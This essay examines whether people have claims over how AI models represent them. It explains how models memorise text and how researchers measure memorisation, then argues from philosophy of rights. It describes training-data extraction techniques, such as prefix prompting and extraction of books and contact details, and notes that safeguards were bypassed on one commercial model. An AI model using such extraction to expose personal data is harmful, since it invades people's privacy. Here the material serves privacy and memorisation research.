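# Does a person have interests in a model's learned representation of them?

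## What a model's learned representation of a person is

AI models that generate text, images or speech learn from very large collections of human work, much of which is about particular people or comes from them. A trained model can often give a politician's birthplace, draw an actor's face or continue a page in a novelist's style. Whatever in the model's numbers makes this possible is its *learned representation* of that person. Many of these people don't know it exists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers take most of their text from the web, often without the consent or even the awareness of the people who appear in it.

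A person can clearly object to some uses of a model, such as faking a recording of their voice. Whether they can object to the representation itself is much less clear, since it may sit in a model for years without anyone asking about them. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the representation can give the person a claim, roughly an interest that someone else has a duty to respect. They disagree partly about values, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about what the representation is. A model contains nothing that looks like an employer's file on a worker, with a name on the cover and a place in a drawer, yet it can describe or imitate particular people.

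Three invented people illustrate the different cases. Hilda Marrack is a bookkeeper in a small town, and her name appears on four web pages: a newspaper report of a planning dispute, the minutes of a council meeting, the results of a charity run and an aunt's obituary. Joel Penhale is a voice actor with several hundred hours of audiobooks and advertisements online. Frances Tulloch is a novelist with ten published books, which reviewers and readers have discussed at length. Suppose developers have trained general models on all of this material without asking any of the three.

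### How training produces weights

A model of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, illustrates the principle with a much smaller function that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. The function might start as Sales = 2 × Advertising + 5,000, which is no better than a random guess. Training compares its predictions with past sales and adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, perhaps producing Sales = 50 × Advertising + 7,500. The 50 and the 7,500 are parameters, or *weights*. Past sales shaped both, but nobody can work out a given year's sales from the weights alone.

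Large models have billions of weights, which start out random. To train a language model, software first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more likely. The Copyright Office gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". One training step on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Another book in the training collection has "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and a step on that sentence raises the probability of "sights" instead.

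When the program reaches the newspaper report on Hilda Marrack, it makes such tiny changes to weights that the model also uses for every other text. Later passages may reinforce or undo these changes. Frances Tulloch's novels, and the reviews that name her characters and quote her lines, change the weights many more times, often in compatible directions.

Image and audio models learn in much the same way. Some image models treat a picture as a row of tokens that follows its caption, and learn to predict those tokens one after another. Others, called diffusion models, learn from captioned pictures to which random noise has been added. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the noise well enough to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture. The Copyright Office extends the general principle to audio, so Joel Penhale's recordings can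 affect a speech model's weights as a novel affects a language model's.

After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model further. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a paper for lawyers, explains how fixed weights produce an answer. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a separate rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Harry" the next token may be "Potter" or "Truman". If the rule always picks the likeliest token, the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Most products pick at random from the likelier tokens, so answers vary even though the weights are fixed. Someone who asks about Hilda Marrack five times might get three different occupations, one of them correct, so a single answer is poor evidence of what the weights hold.

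While it processes a prompt, the model also computes many intermediate numbers, its *activations*. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every user, activations are computed anew for each input. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each of 80 layers produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes the activations at the last token before a reply as the model's working state. A related idea is the *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents one thing, such as a word, a face or a voice. Models learn to give similar things similar embeddings, so a program can compare two voices by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

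### Datasets, outputs and stored notes

The training dataset is a collection of ordinary files, including the full text of the newspaper report on Hilda Marrack. If a developer deleted the files, the model would work exactly as before. An output is also separate from the representation, since it is one sentence, picture or recording that somebody obtained on one occasion. Lemley and Cooper add that services such as ChatGPT and Claude wrap the model in further software, which may filter its outputs. If such a service blocks a request for a page of Tulloch, the model itself may still be able to produce it.

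Chatbots often draw on text that is in neither the dataset nor the weights. If a chatbot finds the planning dispute through a web search, the report enters the prompt, and the model may need no learned representation of Marrack to summarise it. Some chatbots also keep notes on their users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from a person's chat history and writes further statements about them in plain language, each with a degree of confidence. Such notes may be intrusive, and the guesses in them may be wrong, but they are text that a person can read, dispute and have deleted, and they would survive a change of model.

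### Knowledge spread through the weights

What a general model has learned about a named person is, as far as anyone can tell, *diffuse*, meaning it is spread across many weights that are also used for other things. Lemley and Cooper observe that one can point to the 1s and 0s that make up a text file. The people who build models generally cannot point to the weights that store a particular fact, because nobody yet knows how.

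There are partial exceptions. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for single neurons tied to one person or place. (A neuron here is a small unit inside a layer that responds to one pattern and adds something to the activations when it does.) They took 200 popular names and ran several prompts on each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured every neuron's response, z, relative to its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by

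S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

which favours a neuron that responds both strongly and steadily whenever the name comes up. Then they interfered with the winners. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they reversed and tripled the response of the top neuron for Barack Obama. Recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression had a comparably selective effect for 131 of the 200 names. They also replaced names with an "X" and switched on the matching neurons. On questions that the model could already answer from the name, this put a correct answer among its five likeliest continuations 63.3% of the time, against 1.8% when they switched on a neuron belonging to somebody else.

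In one model, Yona and colleagues found neurons that seem to give access to information about some famous people. This is weaker evidence that the model holds a stored record of each person. The effects were less consistent in the other models and clearest for the most popular names, so the test tells us little about someone who appears on only four web pages. Suppressing a neuron while the model runs also leaves the weights unchanged, so a fact that the model can no longer retrieve may still be there. *Darkness Visible* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier research that claimed to find "knowledge neurons", which were supposed to store individual facts. Its replication on 20 prompts found largely the same neurons for nearly all of them, which would be strange if each neuron held a particular fact. Switching off the top twenty made the correct answer more likely, by 8 percentage points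 on average. The paper concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found do differ from name to name, so the criticism does not apply to them directly, but Yona and colleagues also describe them as access points.

### Objects made for one person

Other representations are *dedicated*, meaning that somebody makes them for one person and can store them separately. The plainest example is a speaker embedding. A program computes a list of numbers from a recording of Joel Penhale that captures how his voice differs from other voices, and a speech generator can use the list to read out new text in something close to his voice. A face template serves a similar purpose in face recognition. Companies also make embeddings of behaviour. Google Research's *USER-LLM* condenses the record of a user's activity into an embedding that a language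 model takes in alongside the prompt. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, try to connect such embeddings with written profiles of the same users. A user could read a written profile and object to a line in it, but could not do the same with an embedding, because its numbers mean nothing to a human reader.

*Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of material, can also produce a model or file dedicated to one subject. The Copyright Office mentions DreamBooth, a technique for tuning an image model on a single subject, such as somebody's pet, so that it can draw that animal in new settings. A company could similarly tune a language model on Frances Tulloch's ten novels. If it changes all the weights, it gets a complete new model in which what was learned from her books is mixed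 with everything else the model learned. If it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, it gets an add-on file that users load when they want prose in her style.

These objects rely on a general model that has already learned what voices or sentences are like. Deleting Penhale's embedding does not remove whatever his recordings contributed to the speech model, and anyone with that model and a clip of him can compute the embedding again.

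### The picture of the user in the activations

Hilda Marrack may also talk to a chatbot herself. The model's activations then encode some estimate of who is writing, which researchers call a *user model*. The model can form this estimate from her messages alone, without any web page about her.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display of this estimate for Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older model from Meta. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the attribute from the chatbot's activations. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. The researchers could also change the estimate by pushing the activations in a chosen direction. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting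 flights. After the researchers set the user's class to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

The probes' accuracy does not establish that the model had inferred anything about its users. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran a classifier on only the wording of the same conversations and got 92 to 98%, because the role-played users had revealed their traits in what they wrote. Garg notes that this does not rule out a user model. The objection does not apply to the Hawaii result, which comes from changing the activations. That result shows that the model's answers can depend on such a direction, but not that an ordinary conversation would have produced those activations.

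Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 27,000 real conversations and about 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are messages written to make a model misbehave. They ran two frozen copies of one model and gave the conversation only to the first. They used a matrix A to compress the first copy's activations h into 128 numbers, v = Ah, and a matrix B to turn v into a vector Bv, which they added to the second copy's activations. They trained A and B until the second copy gave the same answers as the first to multiple-choice questions about the user's continent, education and eleven other attributes. The 128 numbers kept nearly everything that probes could find in the full activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing these numbers changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of trials, against 13% for a random edit. However,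 the edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average.

Such a list records the model's guess about the user, which may be wrong. Holmov and colleagues deliberately scored their probes against the model's own answers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tried to recover users' real demographic groups from activations, and its scores were mostly below 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Explicit cues make probing much easier. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) probed for age, gender, race and class in short passages where users introduce themselves. When Holmov and colleagues built a probe in the same style for Llama 3.1, it scored 0.99 on messages with a stated cue and 0.43 on natural ones.

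A mistaken guess can still affect the person. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those words. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the reply. The cause was faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Such descriptions often get details wrong, so the researchers rely on recurring themes, and in this case the training data supported the theme.

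### What can be found and deleted

If Joel Penhale asks a company to delete his speaker embedding, it can search its storage for the embedding and erase it like any other file. Frances Tulloch can ask it to do the same with an add-on trained on her novels. Both deletions leave the general model unchanged. That model's only trace of Hilda Marrack is spread across its weights, so there is no separate item she can ask the company to find and delete. The company could retrain the model without her four pages, which would be very expensive, or try to alter the relevant weights, if it could find them.

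Marrack's user model normally disappears when the computation ends, but providers sometimes cache part of a model's intermediate state so that a later request with the same opening can reuse it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this cache holds numbers computed from the tokens, not the tokens themselves. Developers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and OpenAI may keep entries longer. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says entries usually expire after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, with an extended option of up to 24 hours. A provider could also save, under Marrack's account name, the 128 numbers that Holmov and colleagues extract. She would then have a dedicated representation, based on a guess about her that she never saw.

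## What models retain about people, and how it is measured

Nobody knows which weights hold what a model has learned from Frances Tulloch's novels, so researchers mostly infer what it has retained from its outputs. They prompt the model, compare its answer with the training text, and treat a match as evidence that the weights store that text. This can mislead them, because a model may produce a true sentence about Hilda Marrack that it never saw in training, and it may store a page of Tulloch that no prompt has yet brought out.

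### Memorisation and extraction

A model has *memorised* a passage when its weights encode that passage strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. The usual sign is that the model gives the passage's exact words an unusually high probability. *Extraction* means getting memorised material out, usually by prompting. Lemley and Cooper stress that only memorised material can be extracted, so extracting a passage shows that the model memorised it. A passage may be in the weights even if every attempt to extract it fails.

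Extraction began as a security concern. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text in bulk from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out the pieces that looked memorised. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Carlini's team recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, some with names and contact details. In what became the standard test, later researchers prompted a model with the first half of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the other 50 tokens exactly.

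That test gives only a yes or a no, and it fits real products badly, since most of them pick at random among the likelier tokens. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposed a probability instead, and the main studies of books since 2025 use it. It is the chance that a model, given the start of a passage, continues it word for word. For a continuation of k tokens,

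p = Pr(t₁ | start) × Pr(t₂ | start, t₁) × … × Pr(tₖ | start, t₁ … tₖ₋₁).

A program finds p by running the true passage through the model once and reading off the probability the model gave each token, which avoids collecting thousands of answers.

Suppose the newspaper report on the planning dispute contains the sentence "Hilda Marrack told the meeting that the lane floods every winter". A researcher uses the first six words as the prompt and, treating each word as one token, finds these probabilities for the rest:

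| Next word | the | lane | floods | every | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The probabilities multiply to p = 0.0006, so the model would complete the sentence word for word about once in 1,700 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the researcher needs at least log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − 0.0006) attempts, or about 5,000. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) derives this formula. The yes-or-no test would probably have found nothing, because "lane", at 0.05, is unlikely to be the model's first choice after "the". The number of attempts also matters in law, because the European Data Protection Board considers how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data from a model, as KC and colleagues note.

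### Ruling out a good guess

A probability of 0.0006 does not show that the model memorised the sentence. The model may have guessed the wording, since lanes do flood and people who complain about them at council meetings do say "every winter". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that such a number means little until someone compares it with the model's performance on similar text it cannot have seen.

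Getting a model to produce a passage from its training data is evidence of memorisation only if the same method works less well on text the model never saw. A deliberately silly method shows why. If a researcher pastes in a passage and tells a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will reproduce its training data almost perfectly, but it will do just as well with any other text. In a test with 3,000 passages of training text and 3,000 of new text, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, repeated both at equal rates. A more serious published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a longer target. It got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing all the shots you don't take. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after that model's training had ended. Llama 2 may well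 have memorised Gretzky's line, but success with this method is no evidence that it did.

Their remedy is a calibrated test. The researcher collects N control passages that resemble the one in question but cannot have been in the training data, scores them all by the same procedure, and computes

p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1).

For Marrack's sentence, the controls might be 99 sentences from council reports that the same newspaper published after the model's training ended. If none of them reaches 0.0006, p̂ is 1/100, and a researcher who claims memorisation at that level will be wrong about unseen sentences at most 1% of the time. If thirty of them reach it, p̂ is 31/100, which is too high to support a claim of memorisation. The guarantee is reliable only to the extent that the controls resemble the passage. A high p̂ is not evidence that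 the model has not memorised the sentence, since another prompt might bring it out.

Correcting for what a model could guess matters most for short passages. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and asked the model for the last ten tokens of each. It got 7.54% exactly right, compared with 1.84% for matched passages from outside the training data, so guessing accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. Most personal details are about this short, although a phone number is much harder to guess than the end of an encyclopaedia sentence.

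For long continuations (50 tokens) from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen text such low probabilities that the threshold for claiming memorisation fell to between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ can therefore count as memorised, though nobody could run enough attempts to see the model produce it. The researchers reserve "extractable memorisation" for text that meets the threshold and is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. So a model could have memorised much more of Tulloch's prose than any reader will ever get it to produce.

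### Novels

Books suit these methods because they are long and their wording is distinctive. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, using half of each window as the prompt and computing p for the other half. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

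They found little for most books and most models. The exceptions were extreme, and the table compares one with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Each figure is the share of a book's text that lies in at least one passage with the stated probability or higher.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
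| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The developers trained all three models on Books3, which contains both novels. Llama 1 65B is nearly as big as Llama 3.1 70B but retained far less of *Harry Potter*, so size alone does not explain the differences. Repetition probably accounts for much of the gap between the two books. Lemley and Cooper list duplication in the training data among the few factors known to increase memorisation, and quotations from *Harry Potter* are widespread on the web. An average would have hidden these differences, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 but nearly the whole of Orwell's *1984*.

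In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tested their method for false positives. They ran it on four books published after the Llama models were trained, and on Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Only copyright notices and famous quotations reached the threshold. Phi 4 completed a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both quoted in one book, presumably because they appeared elsewhere in its training data. A match can therefore show that a model memorised some words without showing which copy it learned them from.

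In the most striking case, Llama 3.1 70B generated all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a few words of its opening. Lemley and Cooper put the match at 99.2%, with most of the differences in formatting and British or American spelling. When they tried the same with *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a different story, but its hero was called James Stark and went by the name Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. A word-for-word test would not detect that the model had learned the character. This second result may be more likely for Tulloch, whose books are well reviewed but much less famous than *Harry Potter*. A model could learn her characters while reproducing almost none of her sentences.

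Commercial chatbots add safeguards against reproducing books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports single runs on four models from 2025. Simple requests recovered 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. The researchers recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because it refused to continue after the first chapter. These are the best results, and the researchers had mostly chosen books they already knew Llama had memorised. Across eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

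### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure how much a model can memorise in total. They trained hundreds of small models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, on increasing amounts of data, including random sequences. Random data have no patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised anything it can predict about them. The amount memorised rose as they added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

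*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a lower estimate of about 2 bits per weight, using invented facts that the models saw 1,000 times each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both this figure and the 3.6, and works with a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' procedure on a different set of models but reports only about 0.8. Lemley and Cooper warn that the 3.6 comes from small models trained under special conditions, quite unlike those for a commercial system.

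A rough calculation shows that Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, cannot contain all of its training text. That text, a public collection called the Pile, has 383 billion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold about 25 billion bits, or 0.065 bits per token. If it spread this capacity evenly, it would keep about 3 bits of a 50-token passage, enough to pick one of about nine alternatives.

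The model could still have room for details about Hilda Marrack. Ten random digits take about 33 bits, so at the same rate her phone number would fit into the equivalent of nine or ten weights. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile contains about 278,000 phone numbers in the ordinary US format, which together would use less than 0.05% of the model's capacity. Developers sometimes say, correctly, that a model is far too small to store its training data, but this doesn't show whether it has stored details about Marrack. That depends on which details training reinforces.

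### Contact details

Subramani and colleagues manually checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pile, and prompted six Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text immediately before each one. The largest model, Pythia-6.9B, reproduced 13.6% of these details exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced about a fifth of the email addresses but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers.

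Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that results of this sort show memorisation. An email address often contains its owner's name, and the text before it often does too. A model that has learned how companies build addresses can put together one it has never seen. To test this, they scored how much of each target was already in the prompt, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Across 32 languages, the largest model they tested reproduced 527 email addresses, about 1% of the total, and 118 phone numbers. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The overlap for correct phone numbers was often high because the page had just given a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts with little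 overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

The two studies used different models and training data, so their rates are not directly comparable. Subramani and colleagues did not test addresses from outside the training data, so some of their 13.6% is probably pattern completion. Luo and colleagues excluded every case where the prompt contains a strong hint, though the model may have memorised some of those addresses too. We cannot tell from either result what share of the successful completions needed the training record.

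In one experiment, a model produced real email addresses from a prompt with almost no hints. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, another open model, 5,000 times with an email header whose "From", "To" and subject lines were blank. On average the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the failed energy company Enron, which were in the model's training data. The header invites an email address but doesn't point to a particular employee. Many Enron addresses must appear repeatedly in those emails, unlike an address that appears once, at the foot of some council minutes. Repetition also mattered in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), where models gave the right address for a name quite often if the two had frequently occurred together, and seldom otherwise.

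*On the Privacy of LLMs* cautions against counting a string as retained personal data just because it looks right. A model asked to continue "please send an email to" nearly always writes something in the form of an address, whether or not the address exists.

### Facts about named people

EU law lets people ask for their data to be erased, and the methods for removing facts from a model need a list of the facts. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tried to compile such a list for one person at a time. He took 200 people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. For each person he tested five facts: occupation, languages, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender. He worded each fact eleven ways and measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to the true version than to 100 false ones,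 such as other birthplaces.

The difficulty is that a name is itself a clue. Most models will rate Warsaw a likely birthplace for anyone called Kowalski. Staufer's score tries to subtract this:

s(h, v) = [N(h₀, v) − N(h, v)] − average over h′ of [N(h₀, v) − N(h′, v)]

Here N is the negative log-probability of the sentence, which is higher for sentences the model rates as less likely. The value, such as a birthplace, is v, the person's name is h, a neutral phrase such as "this person" is h₀, and scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe, are h′. The h₀ terms cancel, so s measures how much more likely the model rates the value after the real name than after the scrambled versions. If a true value gets the highest score, Staufer counts the fact as memorised for that wording.

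In Llama 3.1 8B the rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. The well-known people had higher rates in all the models Staufer compared. Larger models also usually scored higher. Pythia-410M, the smallest, scored 4.4% for the lesser-known group and zero for 31 of the 100 people in it. But Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7% on this group, slightly below the 8B version, and Mistral's 24B model scored only about half as high as its 7B model. Staufer suspects that Mistral filtered the larger model's training data or removed duplicates. If so, a developer's choices about data can outweigh an increase in size.

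The result also depends on how memorisation is defined. The rates above are based on how consistently a model gets a fact right across different wordings. If one successful wording is enough, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rises above 80%. Staufer points out that this looser standard may be closer to EU law, under which the test is what someone could retrieve by reasonably likely means.

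The study's lesser-known people all have Wikidata entries, so 22.4% is probably too high for someone like Marrack, who has none. Scrambling one half of a name also removes only part of what the name suggests. "Jane Eod" still sounds like a woman, though it has lost whatever "Doe" implied about her origins. Some of what the score counts as memory may therefore be a good guess from the name.

### Fact, inference and invention

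Suppose a chatbot says that Hilda Marrack spoke at a council meeting about a planning dispute, that English is her first language, and that she once chaired the local chamber of commerce. The first statement may be memorised from the newspaper. The second is probably inferred from her name and the country, and is correct but appears on none of the four pages about her. The third is invented. A reader can't tell which is which from the wording or tone. Checking whether each statement is true would not settle it either, since the newspaper report may be wrong and an invented detail is sometimes right by luck.

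A model can infer things about a person it has no earlier data on. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that large models could work out traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy according to Staufer. The posts contained the information, and the model added only general knowledge about who writes that way. The estimates of a user that Chen and colleagues found in a chatbot's activations are also inferences of this kind.

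Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, then tested names alone, first comparing 100 famous people with 100 invented names on eight models. The models' answers were much more concentrated on a single value for the famous people, which suggests that the models had learned something specific about them. This matches Yona and colleagues' finding that the neurons tied to particular names were clearest for the most popular names. However, concentrated answers were not a reliable sign of such learning. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models gave high-confidence answers about people who do not exist, such as a phone number beginning with "+1" or ambidexterity.

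They then asked 303 EU residents, none of them famous, to run the audit on themselves with GPT-4o. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 attributes they could test. It gave the right sex or gender for 94.4% of those who tested that attribute, the right sexual orientation for 82.9% and the right eye colour for 74.3%. Most people in any group are heterosexual and most first names show gender, so the two highest figures are weak evidence that the model retained anything about these individuals. The researchers give more weight to the eye colour result, because GPT-4o did well even with blue eyes, which are uncommon worldwide.

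The method gives a reason to doubt the published accuracy, though. OpenAI's interface does not let outsiders read the probability of a sentence of their own choosing, so the tool sent the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed with 20 random pairs of letters, and asked it to complete each one. "Bl" leads to blue eyes whoever the person is, while most random pairs lead to no eye colour at all. The tool compares its results with those for an unnamed person, which should remove some of this effect, but the letters could still account for a good deal of the accuracy. GPT-4o may also be guessing from names. It was right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name gave away their background, and 28.4% for the rest.

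Staufer and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from an answer alone whether the model memorised a record, inferred the trait from cues, combined several indirect clues or fell back on what is common in the population. The exceptions are details too specific to guess. The odds of guessing a full date of birth are less than 1 in 35,000, so a correct one for a public figure very likely comes from training data. Most of what a model gets right about a private person is easier to guess, such as gender, language or hair colour.

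If the training set is open, a researcher can also search it for the statement and run the same prompts on matched names that the model never saw. Someone with the weights can suppress the neurons tied to a name, if there are any, and see whether the answer disappears. Marrack can do neither if she is using a commercial chatbot, but she can contribute her own history. The researchers did ask their participants whether they had ever put the information online.

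The participants did not consider 87% of GPT-4o's answers about them privacy violations, even when the answers were correct. Yet 72% of them wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model generates about them, and some of what they wanted erased may never have been in its weights.

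## The argument for a claim over the representation

Most of the people who checked what GPT-4o generates about them wanted to be able to correct or erase it, but people want many things that nobody owes them. Hilda Marrack may want her neighbours to think well of her, but they don't wrong her by failing to. She has a claim over a model's representation of her only if it affects her seriously enough to put somebody under a duty to her.

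### Interests, duties and claims

An interest is anything that makes a person's life go better or worse. In *The Nature of Rights*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988) gives an influential account of when an interest gives rise to a right. He holds that a person has a right if, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty.

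Many interests fail this test. Marrack would benefit if her neighbours asked her to dinner, but they have no duty to ask her. Raz adds that the duty must require conduct that makes a significant difference to the interest. A right can also support one duty without supporting another. The right to life forbids killing, but it may not oblige anyone to do everything possible to keep a person alive. And an old right can produce new duties when circumstances change. Raz thinks the right to take part in politics now obliges governments to publish their plans before they decide on them, because modern bureaucracies are so complex, even though English law imposed no such duty. If he is correct, a claim over a learned representation could rest on an existing right, and it could exist before any court recognised it.

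The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers use the word "right" for four different things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* lists as claims, privileges, powers and immunities. A claim always comes with a duty on somebody else. In the encyclopedia's example, an employee's claim to her wages means that her employer has a duty to pay them. A privilege is the absence of a duty. Someone who imitates Joel Penhale's voice at a party has a privilege to do it. He owes Penhale no duty to refrain, so Penhale has no claim against him. In Hohfeld's terms, people disagree about whether a developer has a privilege to make and keep a representation of Penhale or owes him a duty not to. Penhale could presumably waive that duty, as someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so his claim would amount to a requirement of consent.

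### Five interests and four premises

One interest at stake is avoiding exposure. Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name brought up two old newspaper announcements about the auction of his home over debts he had since settled. In 2014 the EU's highest court let the announcements stay online but made Google remove the links. Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, points out that if the announcements had existed only in print, they would soon have been effectively forgotten, because hardly anyone goes to a library to look up a stranger. A chatbot that recites Marrack's phone number from some council minutes exposes her in the same way those links exposed Costeja González.

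A second interest is in being described accurately. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) imagine a man called Dorian whom anonymous posters falsely accuse of fraud. The posts disappear from the web, but a developer has already trained a model on them. Because Dorian's name is unusual, the model has linked it closely to the accusation, and it mentions the alleged fraud even when someone asks about something else.

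Penhale and Frances Tulloch also have an interest in controlling imitation, since a copy of his voice could advertise something he despises and a model could write novels in her manner. They have an interest in sharing in the value too, because their work helped make products that companies sell. Some people also have an interest in being included, and would be sorry if models learned nothing from them. Basu thinks we have a fundamental interest in shaping our own identity and how we present ourselves to others. This would explain why exposure, misdescription and imitation all bother people, though it has less to do with money.

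The argument for a claim over the representation itself runs as follows.

1. People have interests in what others can know, say and do about them.
2. A model's learned representation of a person affects those interests.
3. Some of those interests are weighty enough to put the developer under duties to the person.
4. Those duties concern the representation itself, and not only its use.
5. So people have claims over the representation itself.

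The first premise needs little defence, since the law of libel already assumes it. The conclusion follows from the premises, because a claim over a representation of you means that others owe you a duty not to make or keep it. Premises 2, 3 and 4 remain to be examined, and any of them might hold for Penhale's voice but fail for Marrack's four web pages.

### A model that nobody runs

Suppose a company trains a language model on text that includes the pages about Marrack, one of which gives her phone number. It then stores the only copy of the weights on an encrypted drive and never runs the model. The weights may well contain her phone number, but nobody learns it. Nobody reads anything false about her, and the company earns nothing from the model. If she had hoped that models would remember her, this one does her no good. She seems no worse off with respect to any of the five interests than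 if the model did not exist, which is a problem for the second premise.

An obvious reply is that the model might still be used, because thieves could break into the vault or a new owner could change the policy. Marrack has an interest in avoiding that risk, which is a good reason for concern about real models, since they are seldom locked away. But suppose the company destroys the only key, so that nobody can ever read the drive. If she then has no complaint, her original complaint was about possible use.

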